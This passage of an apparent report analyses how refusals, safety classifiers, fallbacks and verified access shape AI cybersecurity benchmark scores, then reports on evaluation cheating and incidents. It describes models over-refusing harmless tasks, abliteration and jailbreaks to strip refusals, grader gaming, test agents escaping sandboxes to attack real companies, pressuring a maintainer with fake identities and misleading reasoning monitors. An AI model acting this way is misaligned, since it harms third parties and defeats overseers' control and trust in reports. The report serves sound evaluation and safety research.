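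Anthropic has since relaxed some of its rules. According to thezvi, Anthropic says Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. FrontierBench results support this, with 88% fewer flagged calls and 85% fewer affected trials. By default, Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs. thezvi objects that this favors companies that publish only compiled software, because outsiders can't use the default model to check it for flaws. Anthropic also lets Fable 5.1 search source code, but kept a wider safety margin for that model because of its greater cyber skill. The figures for Fable 5 may therefore not apply to Fable 5.1.

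### When a refusal is the right answer

A low refusal rate is good only if the requests are legitimate. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both refusals of legitimate requests (over-refusals) and failures to refuse harmful ones. They argue that current models rely too much on how a request looks, and found that simple changes in presentation could get most models to attack real sites.

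Under one proposal, an agent would inspect its target before deciding whether to attack it. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transportation systems, and would always accept practice targets, such as CTF servers. For everything else, which includes most security work, the decision would depend on context.

The benchmark has 29 web security challenges based on real organizations in the four protected sectors. Twenty of these come in an easy and a medium version. The easy version is a bare practice page with a planted vulnerability. In the medium version, the researchers' server relays a copy of the organization's real website and inserts a vulnerable page, so the agent seems to be attacking the real site. In the other nine challenges, the agent only has to plan a security test of a real website.

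The researchers run the easy version twice. In one run, the practice page has a local address, and they measure proficiency, *P*, the share of vulnerabilities that the agent exploits. In the other, the same page appears under the real organization's address, and they measure the refusal rate, *R*. They combine the two into a utility score:

*U* = *P* × (1 − *R*)

This is the basic formula from the start of this report, with 1 − *R* as the completion rate and *P* as the success rate. Here *P* covers all the tasks, including those the model refuses in the other run, so there is no need to guess how hard the refused tasks are. The product can still be slightly off if a model mostly refuses the tasks it is best or worst at.

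The next table gives the results for eight models, each with five attempts at the 20 challenges.

| Model | Refused harmless practice page | Utility | Refused realistic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
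| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | 21% |

Dividing utility by the completion rate gives each model's proficiency, which is about 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The large difference in their utility is therefore almost entirely due to refusals. Nemotron Super 120B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, rarely refuses but solves almost nothing.

Several models did the reverse of what the researchers wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused every harmless practice page but none of the realistic sites. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the practice pages, they cited US computer crime law and the real organization's address. Models looked at their target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs on the realistic sites. The planning challenges produced even fewer refusals. Six of the models never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time.

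This reversal may exaggerate how badly the models judge their targets. The instructions for the medium version described an organized security assessment, while those for the easy version gave little context, so the wording may have influenced the models more than the sites did. Refusing the practice page is not clearly a mistake either, because the agent has no proof of permission and the address belongs to a power company or a government body. Jones and colleagues count it as over-refusal because the agent could have checked what was really there, but they accept that an agent can't reliably verify a user's authorization. Trusted-access programs partly avoid this problem by checking users in advance.

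The study covers only web vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested are older than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not compare access levels, so it can't show whether verification would have reduced the unwarranted refusals.

### Two opposite ways to score a refusal

Safety tests and capability tests can score the same refusal in opposite ways. *CyberSecEval 4* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, is adapted from a Meta security suite. One of its tests has 1,000 prompts that ask for help with known attack techniques. One language model analyzes each response, and another judges whether the response is malicious or benign. Refusals automatically count as benign.

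A model that refused every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on Meta's test but zero on Vals AI's CyberBench, which counts refusals as failures. Both scoring methods are reasonable because Meta's test measures how often a model helps an attacker, while CyberBench measures how much security work a user can get done.

Inspect Evals ran a small sample of the attack prompts in April 2026. Two of the models got the same score in very different ways.

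| Model | Malicious answers | Refusals | Benign answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 65% |

Each model gave malicious answers to 8 of the 23 prompts. If refusals counted as failures, Sonnet 4.5's score would fall to 22% and GPT-5.4's would stay at 65%. Even then, the score would not measure capability, because a benign answer may be useless.

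The suite also tests whether models are too cautious, using 750 harmless security prompts. In a sample of 17 of them, GPT-5.4 refused none and Sonnet 4.5 refused one. With so few prompts, a model that refused none could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. Inspect Evals presents these results as a check of its software, not as a ranking of models.

The test for harmless prompts finds refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which does not work well for models with a fallback. When Opus 4.8 answers a question meant for Fable 5, the response may contain no refusal, so the test would count the question as answered even though Fable 5 did not answer it.

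## How task scores change with the access level

A tester can measure how much access affects results by running one model on one benchmark at two access levels. The closest public examples are on the 5 November leaderboard of CyberBench, which has proof-of-concept (PoC) and patch tasks. Vals AI lists three models twice on that leaderboard, once with default access and once under another label.

| Model | Default score | Score under the other label | Change (points) | PoC successes out of 60 (inferred) | Patch successes out of 56 (inferred) |
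|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | 74.58% (CVP) | +19.2 | 15 → 37 | 48 → 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.91% | 70.30% (Cyber Range) | +8.4 | 25 → 34 | 46 → 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | 72.98% (Daybreak Blue) | −3.3 | 38 → 34 | 50 → 50 |

Verified access raised Opus 5.5's score by 19 points, while Daybreak Blue made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the labels mean

CVP is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The label does not show which tier Vals AI used, or whether the run predates the tiers.

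Daybreak Blue is an access tier, so the label doesn't identify the model Vals AI tested. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest` as an alias for its flagship general-purpose models. In September, the alias referred only to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have switched it to GPT-6 Sol before the November leaderboard, but the costs are weak evidence that Vals AI tested the older model. The Blue run cost about $1.02 per million tokens, which is closer to the $0.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol than to the $0.38 for GPT-6 Sol.

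The leaderboard does not define "Cyber Range". The term usually means a simulated network, but CyberBench has none, so here it probably refers to an access arrangement or a test configuration. The Sonnet 5 run labelled "Cyber Range" used 11.36 million tokens per test, almost twice as many as the default run. Fewer blocks could explain the difference, but so could a higher effort setting, so comparing the two runs gives only weak evidence about the effect of access.

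The Opus pair has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the verified run used 43% more tokens. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1 would be cleaner, because Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 70.42% on CyberBench, but the leaderboard has no score for Mythos 5.1.

### Which half of the score moves

The last two columns of the table are inferences from the overall scores. If *P* is the number of PoC tasks a model solves and *Q* the number of patch tasks, and the overall score is the average of the two success rates, then

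score = ½ · (*P*/60 + *Q*/56)

With default access, Opus 5.5 completed 15 PoC tasks (25.0%) and 48 patches (85.7%), for an average score of 55.36%. With verified access, it completed 37 PoC tasks (61.7%) and 49 patches (87.5%), for an average score of 74.58%.

Other combinations fit the scores, because 15 PoC tasks and 14 patches are each a quarter of their track and so count equally. The default score fits 30 PoC tasks and 34 patches, 45 and 20, or 60 and 6. The score with verified access also fits 52 PoC tasks and 35 patches. If the true results were 30 and 34 by default and 37 and 49 with verified access, most of the gain would be in patching.

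Vals AI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a score of 76.31% for that model, with a margin of error of ±5.18 points. The score fits either 38 solved PoC tasks and 50 successful patches, or 53 and 36, and the margin helps to choose between them. The standard error of a success rate *r* on *n* tasks is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). The standard errors of the two tracks average 5.18 points for the first combination (6.22 and 4.13) and 5.27 for the second. The published margin therefore matches the first combination, assuming Vals AI averages the two standard errors.

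For each model, the table uses the combination with the most patches. This is probably right because it gives all three models similar patching skill, but the check covers only GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can verify the numbers in the leaderboard's task menu, which shows the PoC and patch results separately.

On this reading, Opus 5.5 solved 25% of the PoC tasks by default and 62% with verified access, while its patching scores differed by only 2 points. The 19-point gap in the overall score is the average of the 37-point PoC gap and the 2-point patching gap. A security team would therefore gain a lot from verification if it needs to reproduce bugs, but almost nothing if it only wants help repairing known ones.

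Anthropic's rules may explain why the filters affect the PoC track so much. SecurityWeek reports that the default filters on the earlier Claude Opus 5 allow searches of source code but not of compiled programs. A PoC task supplies both, so if Opus 5.5 has similar rules, its classifiers could treat the task as either permitted or prohibited.

The basic formula gives a rough estimate of how much the filters blocked. If verified access changes only the completion rate, and the blocked tasks are no harder than the rest, the default completion rate on PoC tasks was about 41% (15/37) of the verified rate.

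### Which gaps could be chance

Both runs in each pair used the same tasks, so the useful evidence is how many tasks changed result. If access made no difference, a task that changed would be equally likely to go from failure to success as from success to failure. The number of tasks that changed cannot be calculated from the overall scores, but the scores do limit the range it could fall in.

Opus 5.5 solved 15 PoC tasks in the default run and 37 in the verified run. The evidence for an effect of access would be weakest if the two runs had solved entirely different tasks. Even then, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 15 would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

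For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest evidence of an effect would be if the Blue run lost four tasks and gained none. Even this would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because if gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way 12.5% of the time. Whether the Sonnet 5 gap is significant depends on how many tasks changed. Nine gains and no losses would give a p-value of 0.004, but 34 gains and 25 losses would give a p-value of about 0.3.

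Treating the runs as independent leads to the same conclusions about the overall scores. The change is 19.2 points for Opus 5.5, with a 95% margin of about ±10. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is −3.3 points with a similar margin, so Blue could raise or lower that model's score by several points.

Blue might make little difference because GPT-5.6 Sol's default filters apparently did not block much of this work. With default access, the model already solved 38 of the 60 PoC tasks, about as many as Opus 5.5 did with verified access. Blue also hardly changed the completion rate on OpenAI's advanced requests, but there the model itself was refusing.

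### When a refusal looks like lost skill

GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% on CyberBench, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 39.29%. This drop does not necessarily mean that the newer model is much worse at security work.

The inferred results suggest instead that filters may have stopped GPT-6.1 Sol before it could start the PoC tasks. GPT-6 Sol's score is consistent with 40 PoC tasks and 50 patches, while GPT-6.1 Sol's is consistent with no PoC tasks and 44 patches. The PoC track accounts for 33.3 of the 38.7 points between them. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs were also much shorter, averaging under four minutes compared with more than 12 for GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI restricts it more tightly in its access program.

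GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.07% is consistent with solving 46 patch tasks and no PoC tasks, yet OpenAI reported a perfect ExploitBench score for the same model. Irregular found that Astra had improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges in its FrontierCyber suite but solved none of the most difficult ones, labelled Elite.

Vals AI's leaderboard lists no token count for four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. These models also have the four shortest average run times, and all four scores are consistent with zero PoC successes. A score can be consistent with zero only if the true number of PoC successes is a multiple of 15, which would happen by chance for about one score in 15. The chance of all four scores meeting this condition is about 1 in 50,000, so these models probably solved no PoC tasks. Blocking is the likely cause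 for the two OpenAI models, but there is less evidence about the other two.

Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this pattern. With default access, Opus 5.5 scored ten points below Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 scored two points below Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 75.48%, slightly more than Opus 5.5 with verified access. Anthropic does not list Haiku for its verification program, so the model may have fewer filters to lift. Haiku also used almost three times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 did with verified access, which may have helped.

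### How Vals AI marks refusals and fallbacks

Vals AI puts a ban icon on scores that include direct refusals and a split icon on scores affected by a fallback. Hovering over the split icon shows the number of refusals and fallbacks and which models responded. A switch on the table shows the alternative score, which counts tasks affected by a fallback as failures.

In the basic formula, the switch removes the term (1 − *c*) · *f*, the share of tasks that the fallback model solved. The table shows how the switch changes scores for two Claude models whose fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 figures come from Vals AI (2026), and the Fable 5 figures come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in *The Batch*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

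| Model | Benchmark | Published score | Fallbacks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Vals Index (a composite) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 84.64% | 81.27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Vals Index | 74.82% | 74.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | MMLU Pro (academic questions) | 91.59% | 91.58% |
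| Claude Opus 5 | CyberBench (July) | No change | No change |

In the last row, Opus 5 triggered fallbacks on CyberBench, but counting them as failures did not change its score, so Opus 4.8 must have failed every task it took over. The filters may still have lowered Opus 5's score, because it might have solved some of those tasks itself. Changing how fallbacks are counted measures only how much the fallback helped, so measuring the filters' effect requires a run with them off.

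The alternative score can also be too harsh on long tasks, because a single flagged call makes the whole task count as a failure, even if the requested model did most of the work.

Other testers can record the same information with Inspect, evaluation software maintained by UK AISI. Inspect lets a tester name one or more fallback models, which are used only after a safety classifier blocks a model. If every model in the chain declines, Inspect records the stop as `content_filter` and can list the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". This lets the tester separate security blocks from biology blocks, which a count of refusals would combine. The tester has to find refusals written by the model itself some other way, because they don't trigger the fallback.

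### Filters outside security tests

Cyber filters can also affect benchmarks that have little to do with hacking, although their effect is hard to separate from that of other filters. When Vals AI tested Fable 5 in June, the API refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The company therefore added Opus 4.8 as a fallback, which mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU, a test that combines text and images (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

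In Vals AI's published figures, the effect was largest on GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th when questions that fell back to Opus 4.8 counted as failures. The score dropped by 37.6 points, which is the share of the test's questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place. Opus 4.8 may also have answered some incorrectly, so it received at least 37.6% of the test. Fable 5's biology and chemistry filters probably caused most of these fallbacks, as the questions are about science. The Vals Index, a composite score, fell by only 0.2 points, which shows that a composite can hide a large drop in one field.

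*The Batch* also describes results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with outcomes that a grader can check. Fable 5's safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and the evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks where only Fable 5 answered, 17.6% on diverted tasks, and 22.0% overall. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall rate would be about 21%, so the evaluators may have defined refused and diverted tasks differently.

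This test also provides weak evidence about whether filters tend to block harder tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks where only Fable 5 answered and 24.0% overall. If both figures cover the same tasks that Fable 5 faced, the diverted tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. It would then be reasonable to assume here that blocked tasks are no harder than the rest, though that assumption remains doubtful for security benchmarks.

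### Removing refusals from the model itself

Besides relaxing a filter, users of open-weight models can edit the model itself so that it refuses less. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether such editing also changes how well models do security work.

The researchers compared four open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to reduce refusals. The two altered versions of Google's Gemma 4 are described as "uncensored". The altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1 are "abliterated", which usually means that someone found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal and edited the model to suppress it.

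Each model attempted 30 small security tasks five times in an isolated environment. There were five types of task: locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, triggering it, confirming that a patch worked, and writing a report. An automatic check determined whether each attempt succeeded. The models also used the same scaffold to attempt 12 simple non-security tasks, most of which involved diagnosing ordinary bugs.

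| Model | Security tasks, original | Security tasks, refusals reduced | Non-security tasks, original | Non-security tasks, refusals reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Fewer refusals cannot explain the altered Gemma 31B model's gain on security tasks. The original model never refused a security task, and neither telling it that the work was authorized nor using a jailbreak prompt helped. The altered version also did much better on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse.

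Records of individual runs show where the original Gemma model fell short. In one task, a small program contained a path traversal flaw, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. The original model opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but named the wrong function. The altered version named the right function and pointed to the code that caused the flaw. More generally, the altered version was better at citing the evidence that the automatic check tested for.

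Part of the difference may come from the test setup, since the original 31B model may have been a bad match for the scaffold or the answer format. It failed all 60 attempts at the non-security tasks and all 40 at a second set of short coding exercises, which is surprisingly poor for a model with advertised coding ability. With the researchers' first, stricter scaffold, all 50 of its attempts at a subset of security tasks failed because it used the tools incorrectly. A more forgiving scaffold removed those errors, but the model still solved none of the tasks in that subset.

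Editing can also damage a model. The altered version of Llama failed 124 of 150 security attempts because of tool errors, compared with 35 for the original. The small drop in Qwen's success rate could be due to chance.

David and Gervais did not find a clean effect of safety training on security work. They had decided to claim one only if the altered models did better on security, the originals refused or held back more, the losses occurred at security-specific steps, and ordinary coding showed no similar gap. The Gemma pairs did not meet the last condition. The study is also weak evidence about frontier models, since none of the models it tested solved the hardest tasks, which involved triggering flaws and verifying patches.

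Still, how a developer or user reduces refusals affects what a higher score means. Lifting an external filter leaves the model's skill unchanged, so a higher score mainly reflects work that the filter had blocked. Editing or retraining the model can change its skill in either direction. A difference in skill may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 69.8% on the software security benchmark SEC-bench Pro, and GPT-5.5, which scored 63.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The Opus 5.5 pair is better evidence about the effect of access because both results apparently come from the same model.

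### Whether refusals should count as failures

Fable 5's blocks forced testers to choose between what *The Batch* calls "pure" and "practical" evaluation. A pure evaluation is meant to measure the model's own ability, so it leaves out refusals and fallback answers, while a practical one includes them because users encounter them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, chose the practical approach and included answers from Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's index. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included fallback answers and one that counted refusals as failures.

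One argument for counting refusals as failures is that customers get no benefit from a model's skill when it refuses their request. Counting them also keeps the comparison fair in one respect, because every model is scored on the same tasks. If testers excluded refused tasks, a model could raise its score by refusing hard ones.

Excluding blocked tasks from CyberBench could produce a misleading score. If filters blocked all of Astra's PoC tasks and Vals AI left them out, Astra would be scored only on patches and would get 46/56, or 82.1%. That is higher than the leaderboard's top score of 80.36%, but it would not measure half of the skills the benchmark is meant to test. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing all models on the tasks that none of them refused, as Agents' Last Exam did for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself. But on a security benchmark, that would remove much of the offensive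 work that makes the test useful.

The argument against counting refusals as failures is that the score then depends on rules the developer can change at any time. *The Batch* points out that a score with the classifiers on can change whenever they do, while a score without them describes a model the public can't use. The default score is also wrong for a verified customer, who may encounter far fewer blocks, and it dangerously underestimates what an attacker could do after getting past the filter.

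Counting refusals as failures is the better choice for a public leaderboard, as long as the number of refusals appears beside the score. This method shows most users what they would get and does not reward a model for avoiding tasks, but it gives only a lower limit on ability. If filters blocked only the PoC tasks, Astra's score without filters could be anywhere from 41.07%, if it failed every blocked task, to 91.07%, if it solved them all.

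## Rule-breaking in test runs and its effect on scores

Rule-breaking can raise a model's score, unlike refusals and filters, which usually lower it, because an automatic grader gives the same credit for a flag the model looked up online as for one it got by breaking into the target. Testers look for such cases in transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a run.

### How often models try prohibited shortcuts

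AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow, whether or not there is intent to deceive. AISI searched five models' attempts at its cyber tasks and found that all five had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder reports the rates of attempted cheating.

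| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages also match whole numbers of runs out of 475. Five attempts at each of the 95 short tasks AISI had in April would give that total. If the runs were independent, the rates would have 95% margins of error of about ±2 to ±3 points, so chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

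Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not measure how much cheating raised any score. If the monitor caught every attempt, cheating could have added at most 14.1 percentage points to GPT-5.4's success rate, and only if every attempt worked and the model would otherwise have failed all those runs. AISI manually reviews transcripts for its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating. According to AISI, however, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation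 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The limits of transcript review

AISI's rates are lower bounds because the language model that read the transcripts and flagged suspicious runs can miss cases. AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified.

When questioned afterwards, models did not consistently acknowledge breaking the rules, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

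A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, was not reliable evidence either. Models often took a prohibited shortcut without mentioning it in their reasoning. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for such steps, because it adjusts how much it writes. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took that action.

AISI's manual review therefore protects well against obvious shortcuts, such as downloading a published solution, but less well against subtle ones. AISI expects the review to get harder as models improve and warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators too little time for it.

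### Borrowed answers and fooled graders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test logs in late 2025 and found two kinds of successful cheating. The first is solution contamination, in which an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. This can happen even when the task is newer than the model. The second is grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

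| Benchmark | Unintended solution | Cases CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Causing the required effect without the assigned vulnerability | Several tasks, by Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looking up a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Writing code that passes the tests but does not fix the problem | o4-mini: 5 |

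False successes distort scores more on small cyber benchmarks than on large ones. Five false successes in 498 tasks add one percentage point. Three in 40 would add 7.5 points if GPT-5 had one attempt per task, though less if it had several.

Unintended solutions also differ in how much skill they show. A flag copied from a website shows no hacking ability. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but it overloaded the server with data instead. That was a real attack, though much cruder than the one the task was meant to test. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23% instead of 13% if the grader had checked only the flags, but getting the extra flags still took some skill.

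CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model it checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. The rate of attempted cheating is therefore a poor guide to how inflated a score is.

A tester who finds a successful cheat has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks properly, cheats successfully on 10 and fails the other 30. Its score is 70% if the cheats count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 67% (60 of 90) if the tester leaves them out. Counting them as failures is the safest choice for a published score, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. To find out, the tester would have to close the loophole and run the ten tasks again.

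### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, several organizations discovered that agents in their cyber tests had attacked real systems. OpenAI's case was the first to become public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

The software developer Willison (2026) describes the breach as an attempt to get the benchmark's solutions. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Either kind of information could have made a later success meaningless as a measure of the intended skill, though the escape itself was evidence of considerable hacking ability.

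The attack also showed that filters can hinder defenders. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face ran into guardrails when analyzing the breach with US frontier models, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from outside cyber testing, and found no other cases of similar severity.

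| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
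| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. |

Irregular built all four tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had run the models without the cyber filters it puts on released models to measure their underlying ability. In at least the first three incidents, the models still had their ordinary safety training.

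OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular. According to OpenAI, its models, also running with reduced safeguards, reached the internet through a misconfiguration, and one exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the attacks to "a few interactions" in which internet access was unintentionally available.

The incidents probably had almost no effect on Anthropic's average scores, since they involved only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search. But they could distort the result for a single challenge. A model that spends hours attacking the wrong company may fail to find the flag for reasons unrelated to its skill. A grader that checks only for the flag would also give the research model no credit for correctly deciding to stop.

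Anthropic has changed its explanation of these incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models described the real systems as part of a simulation in their reasoning. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the target was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

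Another reason for caution about transcripts is that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led them to classify the attack as harmless.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident in late July happened under different conditions. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

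Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the cyber range without leaving the permitted area. Failures in those runs are weak evidence about ability, because the agents were working from false information. Agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the violations.

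The runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The usual margins of error would therefore probably be too narrow, and it is hard to judge whether Mythos 5 really breaks rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

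### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI published a test of unsanctioned attacks, run entirely in simulation and again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

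Astra often requested permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. The setup may therefore have contributed to the high rate. But AISI also ran a version whose instructions limited the scope to the listed local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket reports that in that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass controls or take destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work.

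These results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and may also measure different things. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model could have a lower rate because more of its attempts fail. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

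A model that follows the rules on one test may still break them on another, so a tester needs to check the transcripts from the benchmark that produced the capability score.

### Realism against containment

Testing a model with its filters off and internet access on gives the most realistic estimate of what it could do for an attacker who has got past the safeguards. These settings also make the test more dangerous, because the agent can reach real targets and no filter stops it from attacking them. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its July incidents. Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" given those settings. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities improved.

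Turning the filters back on would make the tests safer, but they would then measure usable capability instead of unrestricted capability. Testing offline with the filters off still measures unrestricted capability but is less realistic. An offline agent may have to build a tool that a real attacker would download, so its score could understate the danger.

A simulated internet is a compromise, but it makes the test's boundary harder for a model to recognize. Test designers make their networks realistic, so a system that looks real may still be part of the test. In Anthropic's incidents, the false statement that Claude had no internet access made the boundary even harder to recognize. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic therefore asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

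### New safeguards, new scores

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. By the end of August it had resumed both under new rules. Organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards should use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. They should verify the isolation before every test, confirm that each task is solvable and state what is in scope. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that breaks the rules.

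AISI is making similar changes. It now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access, and is adding live monitoring, checks that the intended solution works, and finer network controls for its ranges. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles requests from outside testers for internet access or reduced safeguards. CAISI plans to adopt an updated version of CVE-Bench that closes several loopholes, and Vals AI tightened its own test in CyberBench 1.1.

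These changes make new results more trustworthy but harder to compare with old ones, because each can raise or lower a score even if the model stays the same.

| Change | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No internet access | Lower, because the model can't look up answers or download legitimate tools |
| Stricter grader | Lower, because fewer unintended solutions pass |
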